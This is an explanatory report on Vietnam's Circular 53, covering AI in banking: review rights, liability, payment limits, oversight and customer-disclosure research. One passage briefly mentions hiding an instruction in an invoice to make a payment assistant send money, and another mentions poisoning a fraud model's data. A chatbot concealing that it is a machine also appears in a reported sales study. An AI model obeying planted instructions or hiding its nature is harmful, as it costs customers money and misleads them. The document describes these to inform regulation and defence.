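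The second reading fits the sentence's subject, which is how a bank resolves complaints under its own procedure. It also fits the rest of the circular, which, as reported, puts people above AI, because it lets a person's conclusion override the machine's. A circular ranks below a law, so the SBV could not use one to take away a right to sue that a law gives. The circular also refers to banks' compensation responsibilities, which would make little sense if a bank employee could end the matter.

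A customer can very probably still go to court, though this isn't in any of the reports and the circular's exact wording could complicate it. It is less clear whether she can take a failed complaint to the SBV. The reports describe no such appeal, and the SBV might treat her letter as information for its inspectors without deciding her case.

A court may not be much help to an applicant who was refused a loan. She would have to prove that the bank broke a duty and that she lost money as a result, for instance because she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The extra interest on 60 million dong might not cover a lawyer's fees. For amounts like this, the bank's review will often be final in practice, so it matters more that the rules don't address the reviewer's independence.

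### The bank's liability

Circular 53 makes institutions legally accountable to customers for decisions that AI makes or supports, where the institutions rely on those decisions to provide services. This accountability is broader than the reported right to a review. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at an AI score, the applicant may not be able to demand a review of an "automated decision", but the bank is still legally accountable for the officer's decision.

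Under the circular, a bank cannot reduce its responsibility by citing the AI's autonomy, a third party's results or the system's technical characteristics, according to Tuoi Tre News. It cannot, for example, argue that nobody can trace how a neural network reached its result. Third-party results would include a score from a credit information company or from the software firm that built the model. The bank can presumably still recover its costs from that firm under their contract, but the customer does not have to find out which company made the mistake before she complains.

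The clause removes defences a bank could raise, but it does not give customers a new claim. An applicant who was scored correctly and refused a loan has nothing to be compensated for, and the bank does not owe her a loan just because it used AI. The clause will matter more when the loss is clear, such as when AI sends a payment to the wrong account.

Banks may still rely on exemptions that a law permits. The reports don't list any, but they probably include the AI Law's exceptions to compensation for damage from high-risk systems, such as force majeure. Outside those exceptions, a customer who suffers damage from a high-risk lending system can claim compensation without showing that the bank broke a rule. A customer who applied for a loan of 40 million dong may have to rely on ordinary civil law instead.

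### Exploitation and discrimination

The February draft contained two bans that protect customers who may not think to complain. Vietnamnet reported that one barred banks from using AI to push risky or unsuitable products on people who were vulnerable because of age, disability or money troubles. The other prohibited uses of AI that led to unfair, biased or discriminatory outcomes. Baker McKenzie adds that the draft required banks to monitor and prevent bias in training data, models and outputs, especially regarding gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and socio-economic disadvantage.

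It is uncertain whether either ban survived. None of the reports of Circular 53 mentions them. Lecourrier.vn reports that data must come from clear and lawful sources and that institutions must deal with inaccurate, manipulated or "poisoned" data. Accurate and lawful data can still produce a discriminatory model, so these rules would not replace a ban. Báo Mới mentions the need to control *sai lệch mô hình*, a phrase that can mean bias or plain error. The SBV named model bias among its concerns, so the final text is somewhat more likely to deal with discrimination in some form. If the ban on exploitation was dropped, people in financial difficulty would lose the most, because the AI Law does not name them.

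They are also the easiest people for a bank's software to identify. A bank could use a model to find customers whose balances run out a week before payday and select them for an expensive short-term loan. The draft would have prohibited this if the loan was unsuitable for them, but it would not have stopped the bank from using the same signal to offer a delay in repayments.

The discrimination ban is harder to apply to lending, because a credit model is meant to treat people differently based on their finances. An applicant with a low income will often get a worse score, and "socio-economic disadvantage" cannot sensibly mean that the bank must ignore income. The ban makes more sense if it targets differences in treatment that credit risk does not justify. Suppose the refused applicant has been in her job for only five months because she left work to have a child. The model never uses her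 sex, but it lowers many women's scores for the same reason.

The bank could test for this by comparing how reliably women and men repay at each score. If women who score 610 repay as reliably as men who score 630, the model underrates women. The test is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It also requires data on thousands of customers. The refused applicant's letter would list "a short time in her job" as a factor, but neither she nor the person reviewing her complaint could tell from her file alone whether the model treats women unfairly.

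## What AI may do with customers' money

Under Circular 53, a bank and its customer must sign an agreement before an AI system makes payments automatically, such as paying bills, Tuoi Tre News reports. By contrast, a bank only has to tell customers that its chatbot is AI. The circular also caps the amount that AI may pay out for one customer in a day, regardless of the agreement, and requires closer supervision of systems that handle larger sums.

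### The payment authorization agreement

The payment authorization agreement must specify:

- the types of transaction the AI may carry out
- the most it may pay at one time and in one day
- how long the authorization lasts
- the conditions for suspending it

E-wallet providers need the same agreement, according to VnExpress, and it must also state the customer's right to end it.

A customer might want AI to pay her electricity bill, her son's school fees and her mother's rent. Her agreement could allow up to 4 million dong (about $150) per payment and 9 million a day for six months. It could also make the AI stop if a bill is 30 per cent higher than the last one or if the recipient's account number changes. The AI would have no authority to buy anything else, such as a phone, even for less than 4 million. The condition about account numbers would protect her from a thief who sends a copy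 of the school's invoice with his own account number on it. A limit on the amount would not stop that fraud, because the fees would look normal.

Banks can already make regular payments without asking the customer each time, but a customer who sets up a standing order for rent has approved the recipient, the amount and the date. An AI system may choose one or more of these, so the customer approves a range of payments she has not yet seen. She keeps more control when that range is narrower.

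No report of the circular explains how specific the agreement must be. "Electricity bills" is a type of transaction, but a bank might argue that "transfers and purchases" is one too. The reports mention no maximum duration and no ban on including the authorization in the paperwork for a new account. The bank will normally write the contract, and many customers will probably accept it as quickly as they accept an app's terms of use, so the limits the bank fills in beforehand will matter more to them than the right to negotiate.

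The rules also seem to be written for AI that belongs to the bank or operates on its behalf. A customer could instead give her password to another company's AI assistant, which would log in to the bank's app and make payments. The bank might be unable to tell the assistant from the customer, and the bank would have no agreement with her about AI. None of the reports covers this case.

### Signing the agreement and stopping the payments

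The bank must verify that the person signing is the account holder or a legally authorized representative. Tuoi Tre News reports that for an electronic agreement, the bank must combine a biometric check with at least one other method, such as a face scan and a code sent by text message. A thief with the customer's phone could read the code but would have more trouble with the scan. Requiring both is worth the inconvenience because one false signature could authorize months of payments.

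It is unclear whether this check replaces the ones required at payment. If the existing biometric check on online transactions above 10 million dong also applies to AI, an assistant paying a 12 million dong bill would have to ask the customer for a face scan, and the payment would no longer be fully automatic. Yet Circular 53 sets special conditions for systems that automatically pay more than 10 million dong at a time for individuals, which would make little sense if no system could do so. The State Bank of Vietnam (SBV) may intend the scan at signing to cover later payments, or it may plan to relax the older rule.

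Customers may end the agreement at any time, and the bank must act on the request immediately. The bank must also provide tools to suspend or revoke the authorization. Suspension suits a customer who wants to look into a payment she doesn't recognise before deciding whether to end the service.

A customer whose phone has been stolen can't use a button in the app, so a bank would be wise to let customers stop the AI by telephone or at a branch as well. Even an immediate stop may come too late for a payment that the AI sent a minute earlier. The reports don't say who must try to recover that money. The customer also has to remember that bills the AI was paying, such as school fees, are still due.

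### Thresholds and daily caps

The circular sets thresholds and caps. The thresholds determine whether a system is high-risk, and so how closely the bank must supervise it, but a bank may exceed them. The caps are the most that AI may pay out for one customer in a day.

| | Individual customer | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| System is high-risk if it makes a single payment above | 10 million dong ($380) | 50 million dong ($1,900) |
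| System is high-risk if its payments in one day total more than | 20 million dong ($760) | 100 million dong ($3,800) |
| Daily cap on payments by AI | 100 million dong ($3,800) | 500 million dong ($19,000) |

A system is also high-risk if it decides by itself on loans of 50 million dong or more. The reports give this as one figure for all borrowers. Unlike the loan threshold, the threshold for single payments excludes the figure itself, so a payment of exactly 10 million dong does not make a system high-risk. Ánh Tuyết (2026), in *Quy định mới về AI ngành ngân hàng*, gives the same two thresholds.

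The figures in the table come from the body of the Tuoi Tre News article, not from its mistaken headline.

The daily total must also stay within the bank's own internal limits, according to Lecourrier.vn. A customer can therefore have three daily limits, set by the circular, her agreement and the bank, and the lowest one applies. If her agreement allows 60 million dong a day and the bank's limit is 40 million, the AI must stop at 40 million, well below the circular's cap.

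None of this restricts payments customers make themselves, as Khả Văn (2026) explains in *Quy định mới áp dụng với giao dịch chuyển khoản*. A customer whose AI assistant has already paid out 100 million dong can still transfer more in the app that day.

### Three payments in one day

An AI system makes three payments for the same person on the same day:

| Payment | Amount | Total so far that day |
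|---|---|---|
| First | 9 million dong | 9 million dong |
| Second | 8 million dong | 17 million dong |
| Third | 6 million dong | 23 million dong |

Each payment is below 10 million dong, so none alone would make the system high-risk. The third takes the day's total past 20 million, which makes the system high-risk. The total is still 77 million below the cap, so all three payments are allowed if the agreement and the bank's own limits permit them. Without the daily threshold, a bank could keep a system out of the high-risk class by programming it to split a bill of 23 million into three parts.

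According to Thanh Xuân, a system that carries out transactions automatically is high-risk if it performs at least one of the listed types of transaction. One customer's transaction of 23 million dong is therefore enough to make the whole system high-risk, including the part that tops up other people's phones with 50,000 dong. The bank must then monitor the whole system continuously.

A bank has to classify its system before launch, so it must consider what the system will be able to do. If it plans to offer agreements of up to 25 million dong a day, it should treat the system as high-risk from the start, even if few customers spend that much.

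The bank could also stay out of the high-risk class by blocking automatic payments above 10 million each or 20 million a day. In the example, the AI would make the first two payments and then ask the customer about the third, because only 3 million of the daily limit would be left. If she approved the 6 million herself, it would probably no longer count as an automatic payment. This design is attractive for a bank's first payment assistant because it avoids the heavier duties and would still cover most household bills. The bank would still need a signed agreement, since the reports don't limit that duty to high-risk systems.

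### Losses that the limits do not measure

The thresholds apply to each customer separately, however many customers a system serves. If a faulty update made an assistant send 9 million dong to the wrong account for each of 10,000 people, the total loss would be 90 billion dong (about $3.4 million), yet no customer's payments would have passed either threshold. The AI Law's general test of significant harm might still make this system high-risk, and a careful bank would treat it that way. But the payment thresholds would not require it, and none of the reports mentions a threshold for a system's total payments.

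A daily cap also limits only how fast a customer can lose money. If an error drains 100 million dong a day from a business owner's personal account and nobody notices for ten days, she loses 1 billion dong (about $38,000). An overall limit in the agreement, such as 200 million dong for its whole duration, would hold her loss to that amount. The reported terms include limits per payment and per day but not an overall limit, so customers who want one may have to ask for it.

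It is also unclear which payments a bank must add together. A customer might have one AI system that pays bills and another that shops for her, each spending 15 million dong a day. Neither passes the daily threshold of 20 million on its own, but together they spend 30 million. The reported wording of the cap refers to each customer, so the bank should probably add up the payments of all of a customer's AI systems. It has no obvious way to count AI payments at other banks, so someone with agreements at three banks could have AI spend up to 300 million dong a day.

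### How the limits changed after August

Hoang Minh Tien of the SBV's Information Technology Department described an earlier version of the limits at the August seminar. Several of the figures Tuoi Tre News reported at the time differ from the final ones.

| | Plan in August | Circular 53, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments for individuals | From 10 million to under 100 million dong | Up to 100 million dong a day |
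| Automatic payments for organisations | From 50 million to under 500 million dong | Up to 500 million dong a day |
| Payments above the limit | A person must approve them | No procedure reported |
| Daily totals that make a system high-risk | None reported | Above 20 million dong for individuals, 100 million for organisations |
| Loans that make a system high-risk | From 50 million to under 200 million dong at people's credit funds, or under 400 million elsewhere | 50 million dong or more |

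In the August range for payments, the lower figure was most likely where the high-risk class began, as it is now, and the upper figure was the point at which a person had to take over. The range cannot mean that AI was allowed to pay 10 million dong but not 5 million.

The payment rules seem to have become stricter. In August the limits apparently applied to each transaction, so AI could have made two payments of 60 million dong for the same person in one day. Together, those payments would now exceed the daily cap by 20 million dong. The August article may have omitted an existing daily limit, but it refers throughout to the size of transactions.

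The rules on loans, by contrast, seem to have been loosened. The August plan capped the range, with a lower cap for people's credit funds, the small cooperatives that lend mainly to their own members. A person would presumably have had to decide on loans above the cap. Reports of the final text give only the range's starting point, 50 million dong. If those reports are complete, AI may decide by itself on a loan of 2 billion dong (about $76,000), provided the bank applies the controls for high-risk systems.

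It seems odd to limit payments that a customer has authorized while leaving loans without a ceiling, perhaps because a mistaken payment takes the customer's money, whereas a bad loan mostly costs the bank, which already has a motive to be careful. That motive gives less protection to borrowers who are lent more than they can repay and to good applicants whom the system refuses. Alternatively, the SBV may have kept a loan ceiling that the press overlooked. Ánh Tuyết, VnExpress and Lecourrier.vn all give the figure of 50 million without an upper limit, but they may have relied on the same announcement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

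### Checks before launch

Reports of Circular 53 confirm that banks must classify their AI systems by risk, but they don't mention the security tests and impact assessments that the February draft required before launch. If the SBV removed these requirements, the AI Law's conformity assessment for high-risk systems would partly replace them.

A payment assistant's classification depends mainly on the payment limits the bank sets for it. A security test would show whether an outsider can make the assistant send money, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice. An impact assessment would cover how its mistakes could affect customers, for example by leaving a tenant's account empty on the day the rent is due.

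According to Baker McKenzie, the draft also required plans for safe operation and for incidents. One example of a readiness criterion was accuracy, which means little without the number of payments. An assistant that chooses the right recipient 99.9 per cent of the time would still send 40 payments a day to the wrong place if it made 40,000 a day. The draft, as summarized, let each bank define its own criteria, so a bank could have chosen ones that were easy to meet.

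### Monitoring, overrides and the emergency stop

The draft seems to have required continuous monitoring of every AI application. If the SBV narrowed this duty to high-risk systems, as the reports suggest, an assistant that stays below the thresholds could run with less supervision, even with 10,000 users.

In a payment system, the monitoring staff might override one of the AI's decisions by cancelling a transfer, adjust the system by lowering its limit for new recipients, or suspend all its payments to one company. The emergency switch stops the AI or isolates it. Isolation could mean cutting its connection to the payment network but leaving it switched on so that engineers can find out what went wrong.

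These powers work better for loans than for payments. A loan officer can reverse an approval before the bank hands over the money, but a transfer may reach the other account in seconds, before an employee has looked at it. Staff will therefore mostly prevent further wrong payments rather than the first one. A bank could give them more time by holding unusual payments for half an hour, but this would delay some legitimate ones.

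A bank can more easily promise to return to manual operation after a serious incident than do it. If an assistant that pays 40,000 bills a day stops at three in the afternoon, employees can hardly pay the rest by hand before midnight. More realistically, the bank could send each customer a list of their unpaid bills so they can pay them themselves. For loans, the bank needs enough employees who can still assess an application, and it may have fewer of them each year that the AI does the work.

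The draft also required banks to explain a system's abilities and limits to the employees who used it, and to deal promptly with their feedback. Both duties could help a bank notice problems early. A call-centre worker who has taken six calls about the same wrong payment, for example, may know about a fault before any monitoring tool detects it. Neither duty appears in reports of the final text.

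Baker McKenzie also lists updates and safe decommissioning among the stages that the draft required banks to control. Both matter for consent, because a year after a customer authorizes one version of an assistant, a different model may be spending her money under the same agreement. None of the reports covers whether the bank must then ask her to sign again.

### Data and outside suppliers

The circular's rules on data, including "poisoned" data, cover training, testing and daily operation, according to Lecourrier.vn. Banks must also prevent leaks.

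Poisoning means planting false examples in the data a model learns from. Criminals could send hundreds of small, harmless payments to an account they control so that a fraud-detection model learns to treat the account as safe, then use the account to receive stolen money. Manipulated data can also cause harm after training, such as when a payment assistant reads a forged invoice. Leaks are a particular danger for such an assistant because it needs data on whom the customer pays, how much and when. A thief could use that information to write a very convincing false bill.

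Many banks will buy their AI from other companies, so much of the data and all of the model may be outside their control. The draft required banks to make sure that their suppliers were competent, keep the supply chain secure, arrange independent audits and keep checking the suppliers' models. Continued checks matter because a supplier can change a model after the bank has tested it, and the new version may behave differently.

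Small lenders would find these duties hardest to meet. A large bank can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't allow audits, but a people's credit fund with a few employees has little influence over a software company and may not have anyone who can judge an audit's results. The fund might have to choose a simpler product or do without AI.

The reports don't confirm that the duties to audit and check suppliers are in the final text. Thanh Xuân lists third parties and supply chains among the risks that led the SBV to issue the circular, so the SBV is unlikely to have dropped the subject entirely. Banks also remain liable to customers for AI they buy, which gives them a reason to check their suppliers even if no article requires it. A small lender may still skip an audit if it would cost more than the lender's expected losses.

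### Reporting serious incidents

No report of Circular 53 mentions the draft's two deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the SBV, which were 24 hours after detection and five working days after the repair. VnExpress describes what a bank must do after a serious incident, including using the emergency switch and limiting the damage, but does not mention a report to the SBV. This is only a modest reason to doubt that the deadlines survived, because a newspaper might leave out paperwork that its readers never see. Until it has checked the official text, a bank can safely prepare to report within 24 hours, which will also satisfy any longer deadline.

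The draft counted its reporting deadlines from when the bank noticed a fault and when it finished the repair, so the first report could come days after the fault began. If an assistant starts sending money to the wrong accounts on a Monday and the bank notices at nine on Wednesday morning, the first report is due at nine on Thursday, three days after the fault began. If the bank finishes the repair on Friday of the following week, the second report is due by the Friday after that. The summary of the draft mentions no deadline for the repair.

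Counting the reporting deadline from detection is reasonable, because a bank can't report a fault it doesn't know about. But a bank with poor monitoring could report a fault weeks after it began and still be on time. Continuous monitoring makes such a delay less likely for high-risk systems.

Much also depends on what counts as "serious", which the reports don't define. One wrong payment of 9 million dong may not qualify, but 10,000 of them surely would. The draft allowed the SBV to request further reports at any time, but the SBV would first need to know that something had happened. The reporting duties Baker McKenzie describes are all owed to the SBV, not to customers, so a customer whose assistant had paid the wrong account might first learn of it from her bank statement.

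## How Vietnamese banks use AI

Vietnamese banks now handle most transactions through apps and other digital channels, and they have added AI to many parts of their services. Customers can see some of this AI, such as a chat assistant in an app, but they can't see the model that scores a loan application. Nearly all the published figures come from banks, their suppliers or officials who promote digital banking, so they are better evidence of what banks have launched than of how well the AI works.

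### The scale of digital banking

The State Bank of Vietnam's *Banking sector continues to promote its pioneering role in national digital transformation* (2026) reports that nearly 89 per cent of people aged 15 and over have an account. Its *First meeting in 2026 of the banking sector's Steering Committee* (2026), published a few months earlier, reported more than 87 per cent of adults at the end of 2025. On these figures, about one adult in eight or nine has no account.

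Many credit institutions carry out more than 95 per cent of their transactions digitally (Viet Nam News, *Governor urges banks not to trade safety for digital transformation growth*, 2026). In June, Nguyễn Hưng, chief executive of the private bank TPBank, put the share at 95 to 99.5 per cent for many banks, including his own (Vietnam Investment Review, *Banks accelerate AI adoption*, 2026). These are shares of each bank's own transactions, so they exclude cash purchases.

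In the first half of 2026, people and companies made more than 15 billion cashless payments worth over 190 quadrillion dong (about $7.2 trillion), according to Báo Chính phủ's *Ngân hàng số tăng tốc, dữ liệu và AI mở đường* (2026). The number of payments rose 34.28 per cent from a year earlier, but their total value rose only 12.24 per cent, so the average payment shrank by about 16 per cent. Digital payments are spreading to smaller purchases, most of which would fall below the circular's 10 million dong threshold if an AI system made them.

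### Which uses customers can see

At the August seminar, Hoang Minh Tien of the SBV listed the main uses of AI in banking, Vietstock reported. The table covers those most likely to affect ordinary customers. The last column shows how the duty to give notice when AI interacts directly with customers applies to each use.

| Use | What the customer sees | Does the notice duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and app assistants | A conversation on screen | Yes |
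| Voice hotlines | A voice on the phone | Yes |
| eKYC (remote identity checks) | A camera screen in the app | Unclear |
| Credit scoring | Usually nothing | Apparently not |
| Loan assessment | The bank's decision | Apparently not |
| Fraud detection | Nothing, a warning or a blocked payment | Apparently not |

### Chatbots and app assistants

TPBank added an assistant called T'AioX to its app in August 2026. Customers can ask it in ordinary language to find a transaction, add up their spending or suggest a suitable service, as Mạnh Đức and Kim Ngân (2026) report in *Tìm kiếm “Ngân hàng ứng dụng AI toàn diện” năm 2026*. The assistant handles 500,000 to 600,000 requests a month. The number of customers is probably smaller, since one customer can make several requests in a conversation. That customer needs only one notice about AI, at the start of the conversation.

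Dân trí's launch article, *TPBank ra mắt T’AioX* (2026), describes the assistant as a *chuyên gia*, or "expert", in digital banking. The word normally refers to a person. The article also says that the product uses AI, but a customer who saw only the word "expert" in the app might not realise it.

T'AioX started in August, so TPBank reportedly has until 1 March 2027 to make it comply with Circular 53. But the AI Law has applied to T'AioX since its first day, so customers should already be able to recognise it as AI.

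Cake by VPBank, a digital bank, built its own chatbot on a large language model. The Vietnam Banks Association reports that Cake serves five million customers with 250 employees. Cake has no branches that customers can visit if they distrust the chatbot, so they depend more than an ordinary bank's customers on the chatbot and on a clear way to reach an employee.

Hưng said in June that chatbots and other AI tools had taken over most of TPBank's conventional support work. Neither his account nor the one about Cake includes the share of wrong answers, which would matter more to customers than the number of requests.

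### Voice hotlines

Vietnam International Bank (VIB) turned to AI because its few hundred customer service employees could not answer 15 per cent of calls, and it would have needed 50 to 60 more people to keep up. Its deputy chief executive, Tran Nhat Minh, told a conference in October 2025 that the share of unanswered calls fell to 3 per cent after the bank introduced AI. *Vietnam's private lender VIB boosts data warehouse with AI and human oversight* (Do Lan and Chau Anh, 2025) also reports his claim that 93 per cent of customers in a survey were satisfied with the AI's responses.

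If the figures are right, the fall in unanswered calls helps customers, such as those who need to report a lost card. But answering a call does not necessarily solve the customer's problem. The satisfaction figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were surveyed, what they were asked, and whether they knew they had spoken to AI. Some may have thought they were rating a human employee.

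Minh said the system has voice recognition and a returning caller's name appears on a screen. A screen is useful mainly to an employee, so people presumably still handle some calls. If the software identifies callers by their voices, that is verification, and even the February draft's notice for biometric classification might not have covered it.

The notice duty clearly applies to a hotline on which AI talks to customers, such as VIB's. It may take effect for VIB later than customers expect, because the bank's system was running well before the AI Law and so has the longest grace period.

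### Identity checks

Customers go through eKYC when they open an account, get a card or apply for credit remotely, so an error at this step can keep them from using any of the services that follow. CafeF's *Chuyển đổi số ngành Ngân hàng* (2026) describes it as the gateway to digital banking. By 31 July 2026, institutions had biometrically verified more than 167.8 million individual customer records against chip-based identity cards or the government's VNeID app, Viet Nam News reported. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so the total must count many of them at more than one institution.

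The figure doesn't show how often the software rejected genuine customers. A customer whose face has changed since her identity photo, or whose phone has a poor camera, may fail the check several times. Telling her that AI is comparing the pictures wouldn't help her much. The duty to explain automated decisions that affect access to services would help her more, if the SBV treats a failed check as such a decision.

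### Credit scoring and loan assessment

Tien told Viet Nam News in August that AI can recommend a credit limit for each group of customers to support the departments that make the decisions. Báo Chính phủ reported that Bùi Quang Cương, a deputy chief executive of TPBank, described a similar role for AI at a press conference that month. He said models score applicants, estimate their ability to repay and shorten the approval process. For companies, they can also analyse cash flow and supply chains.

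TPBank has published unusually specific figures for the time AI saves. According to Mạnh Đức and Kim Ngân, twelve groups of applications saved 8,283 working days, including 2,400 on analyzing financial statements. At 250 working days a year, that is a year's work for about 33 people. The saving is useful but modest for a bank with more than 60 AI applications, and it suggests that many of them help employees with parts of a task.

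A business may also apply for a loan through a company that is not a bank. MISA, a software firm, runs a lending platform that uses businesses' accounts, invoices and cash flow to connect them with 16 banks. Its deputy general director told Viet Nam News that applying takes five minutes, approval comes within a day, and 36.2 per cent of applications succeed. Some of the other applicants may have given up before a bank decided. Viet Nam News doesn't specify whether AI or bank staff make the decisions. If AI makes them, thousands of small businesses could be entitled to ask for the reasons behind them.

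None of these scoring systems needs to talk to the applicant, so the notice duty, as reported, does not reach them.

### Fraud detection

TPBank uses AI to look for unusual transactions as they happen. According to Mạnh Đức and Kim Ngân, the bank reported in October that it had blocked more than 400 billion dong (about $15 million) in risky transactions, issued warnings about more than 100,000 transactions and protected over 52,000 customers. Some of the blocked transactions may have been honest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the 400 billion dong was really in danger without knowing how many payments the system stopped by mistake.

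A customer whose payment goes through never learns that AI checked it. If she gets a warning, she sees the system's output but hardly interacts with the system. The right to an explanation is more useful to her if the bank blocks the payment.

The State Bank of Vietnam (SBV) runs its own warning service, the System for Intelligent Monitoring and Oversight (SIMO), which flags accounts that show signs of fraud and can warn customers before they send money to them. By 6 August, according to the SBV, SIMO had warned more than 4.9 million customers, and more than 1.6 million of them had suspended or cancelled transactions worth over 5.5 trillion dong (about $210 million). CafeF gives a figure of 5 million *lượt* (occasions) by 14 August, which may count the same person more than once.

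About a third of the customers who received a SIMO warning stopped their payments. This is some evidence that Vietnamese customers act on messages from their bank, although without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway. It is little evidence of how customers respond to AI notices, because a SIMO warning concerns a particular transfer and a possible loss, while a notice that a chatbot is AI doesn't call for such urgent action.

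The SBV has also asked banks to offer a delay on large online transfers to unfamiliar accounts. Customers would set their own limit, and the delay would apply to transfers above it to any account that had not received that much from them in the previous 12 months. If the service covers payments made by AI, customers would have time to stop a mistaken one.

### Who makes the decisions today

An executive at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that people still take part in payments at most banks. Speaking only of their own bank, the executive also said that people check loan approvals.

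If the claim about payments is right, few systems, if any, exceed the circular's payment thresholds today, because those thresholds count only payments that AI makes automatically. The functions TPBank has publicised for T'AioX, such as finding transactions and adding up spending, do not move money either. The SBV has set these limits before most banks need them, so banks can design payment assistants to fit the rules, but the SBV chose the amounts with little local experience of what goes wrong.

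The loan threshold may already matter more. Cake uses over 20 scoring models and processes 700,000 credit applications a month, according to the Vietnam Banks Association. If all 250 employees did nothing but review applications, each would have to review nearly 130 every working day, spending less than four minutes on each. Most of them obviously have other work, so software probably decides many applications with little or no human attention. The system would be high-risk if it decides by itself on any loan of 50 million dong or more, but the association's account doesn't include loan sizes.

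Other banks seem much less automated. In March, Huyen Thuong (2026) reported in *AI deployed in banking sector* that many banks still relied heavily on people for appraisal and approval, and that most pilot projects fell short of expectations because the data were missing, inconsistent or late. Lưu Danh Đức, a deputy chief executive of LPBank, said banks had plenty of data they could not use. Bankers have little to gain from exaggerating such problems, so these remarks deserve more weight than a launch announcement.

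They also conflict with a more optimistic claim by Đào Minh Tú, the general secretary of the banks' association. He said in October that AI had helped many banks cut operating costs by 20 to 40 per cent, according to Viet Nam News' *Customer trust, resilience shaping the future of banks in AI era* (2026). He did not name any of the banks in the reported remarks. Four months earlier, Vietnam Investment Review had noted that relatively few banks had disclosed how much AI reduced their costs.

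### Errors, fraud and complaints

VIB pays its employees 100,000 dong (about $3.80) for each AI error they find. The scheme is a sensible way to catch mistakes and is also evidence that the bank's AI makes them. In their article, Do Lan and Chau Anh don't say how many errors employees have reported or whether any affected a customer.

Officials and bankers have otherwise spoken about harm in general terms. Tú warned in August that poor data could lead to biased results that infringed customers' rights. Tien warned that criminals could use deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice, to get past biometric checks. Neither gave an example of a customer this had happened to, and SIMO's figures don't separate AI-aided fraud from other kinds.

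Huyen Thuong reports that organisations have caused serious data breaches by putting financial and customer data into public AI tools. The article doesn't identify the organisations, so it is unclear whether any were Vietnamese banks. Such leaks come from employees' use of AI, so telling customers when they are talking to a chatbot would not prevent them.

The shortage of published cases is weak evidence that customers are safe, because an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan will probably complain about the bank rather than its AI, and banks have little reason to publicise a chatbot's mistakes. Counting complaints about automated decisions separately would be more informative than any of the adoption figures.

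### The first three weeks

On 22 October, Deputy Governor Phạm Tiến Dũng urged banks to study the SBV's rules on AI safety and apply them rigorously, Viet Nam News reported. Since the circular took effect on 15 November, no bank appears to have announced how it tells customers that it uses AI. Banks may still be complying, since they could add a sentence to a chat window without issuing a press release, and systems that were already running have until March.

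Newspapers gave the notice duty little prominence when the circular took effect. The day before, Dân trí's *AI tự động chuyển tiền trên 10 triệu đồng* (2026) had a headline about automatic transfers of more than 10 million dong. Ánh Hồng's *Giao dịch cá nhân từ 10 triệu đồng/lần do AI thực hiện* (2026) led with the same threshold on 16 November. Customers who saw only these headlines would have learned about a kind of payment their bank probably doesn't offer yet, but not that the bank must tell them when the voice on its hotline is AI.

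## Experiments on AI disclosure and human review

Circular 53's two main protections for customers are a notice that they are dealing with AI and a human review if they dispute its decision. Researchers in other countries have tested similar notices and reviews. Their results on notices can seem contradictory because they measured different outcomes. A customer may notice the disclosure, trust the bank less, decline to buy, catch a wrong answer or ask for a human employee, and a notice can affect one of these without affecting the others.

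### Sales calls from a chatbot

The best-known experiment took place at a financial services company in Asia. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned customers to receive a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human employee. Document Media, a trade publication, reports a sample of 6,255 customers. Some of the customers called by the chatbot were never told that it was one. Others were told at the start of the call or only later, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

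A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a chatbot sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent and calls became much shorter.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The same software sold well when customers didn't know it was a machine, so Luo and colleagues attributed the lost sales to prejudice against machines. But sales are a poor measure of how well a caller serves customers, since a good salesman can sell people things they don't need. The disclosure clearly hurt the company, but it may or may not have hurt the customers.

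The loss was smaller when the disclosure came late and when customers had used AI before. Vietnamese banks cannot delay disclosure, because they must tell customers from the start. Customers' experience with AI is more relevant, because far more people have it now than in 2019.

A later experiment in China found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers on the freight platform YunYou. Drivers were about 11 per cent less likely to respond when the chatbot identified itself at the beginning. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 79.7 per cent, because responding to a call takes less commitment than buying something, and drivers on a freight platform have an interest in hearing about work.

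Xu and colleagues also made the voice sound more human by adding interjections and filler words. This increased the response rate, the length of conversations and drivers' intention to accept orders by 5.6 to 26.9 per cent. A Vietnamese bank could likewise disclose the AI in the first sentence of a call and have it use filler words after that. No report of Circular 53 mentions a ban on this, but it seems to conflict with the AI Law's requirement that people be able to recognise AI while they use it.

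Attitudes may also have changed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served only as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT, a human adviser or nobody, and the researchers told them truthfully whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they chose to donate. Donating to charity is very different from taking out a bank loan, but the result is a reason not to assume that customers in 2026 dislike machines as much as customers did in 2019.

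### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested trust instead of sales. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to Verdict, a business technology site. In most of the examples that have become widely known, a person or firm admits to using AI in their own work. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results:

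| Who disclosed the use of AI | Whose trust fell | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

The penalty also appeared among people who used AI often. It was smaller, but still present, among those who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

The closest parallels in a bank are a loan officer who tells an applicant that AI helped assess the application, and a call-centre agent who tells a caller that software is suggesting the replies. Circular 53, as reported, doesn't clearly require a notice in either case, and these results suggest that banks will seldom volunteer one. The results are weaker evidence about chatbots that identify themselves, because the customer has no human professional to suspect of cutting corners.

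People lost trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a bank can't expect to keep customers' trust just because the law requires the notice. But people lost even more trust when a third party exposed the use of AI, so a bank that is tempted to stay silent should allow for the chance that a customer or a journalist will find out.

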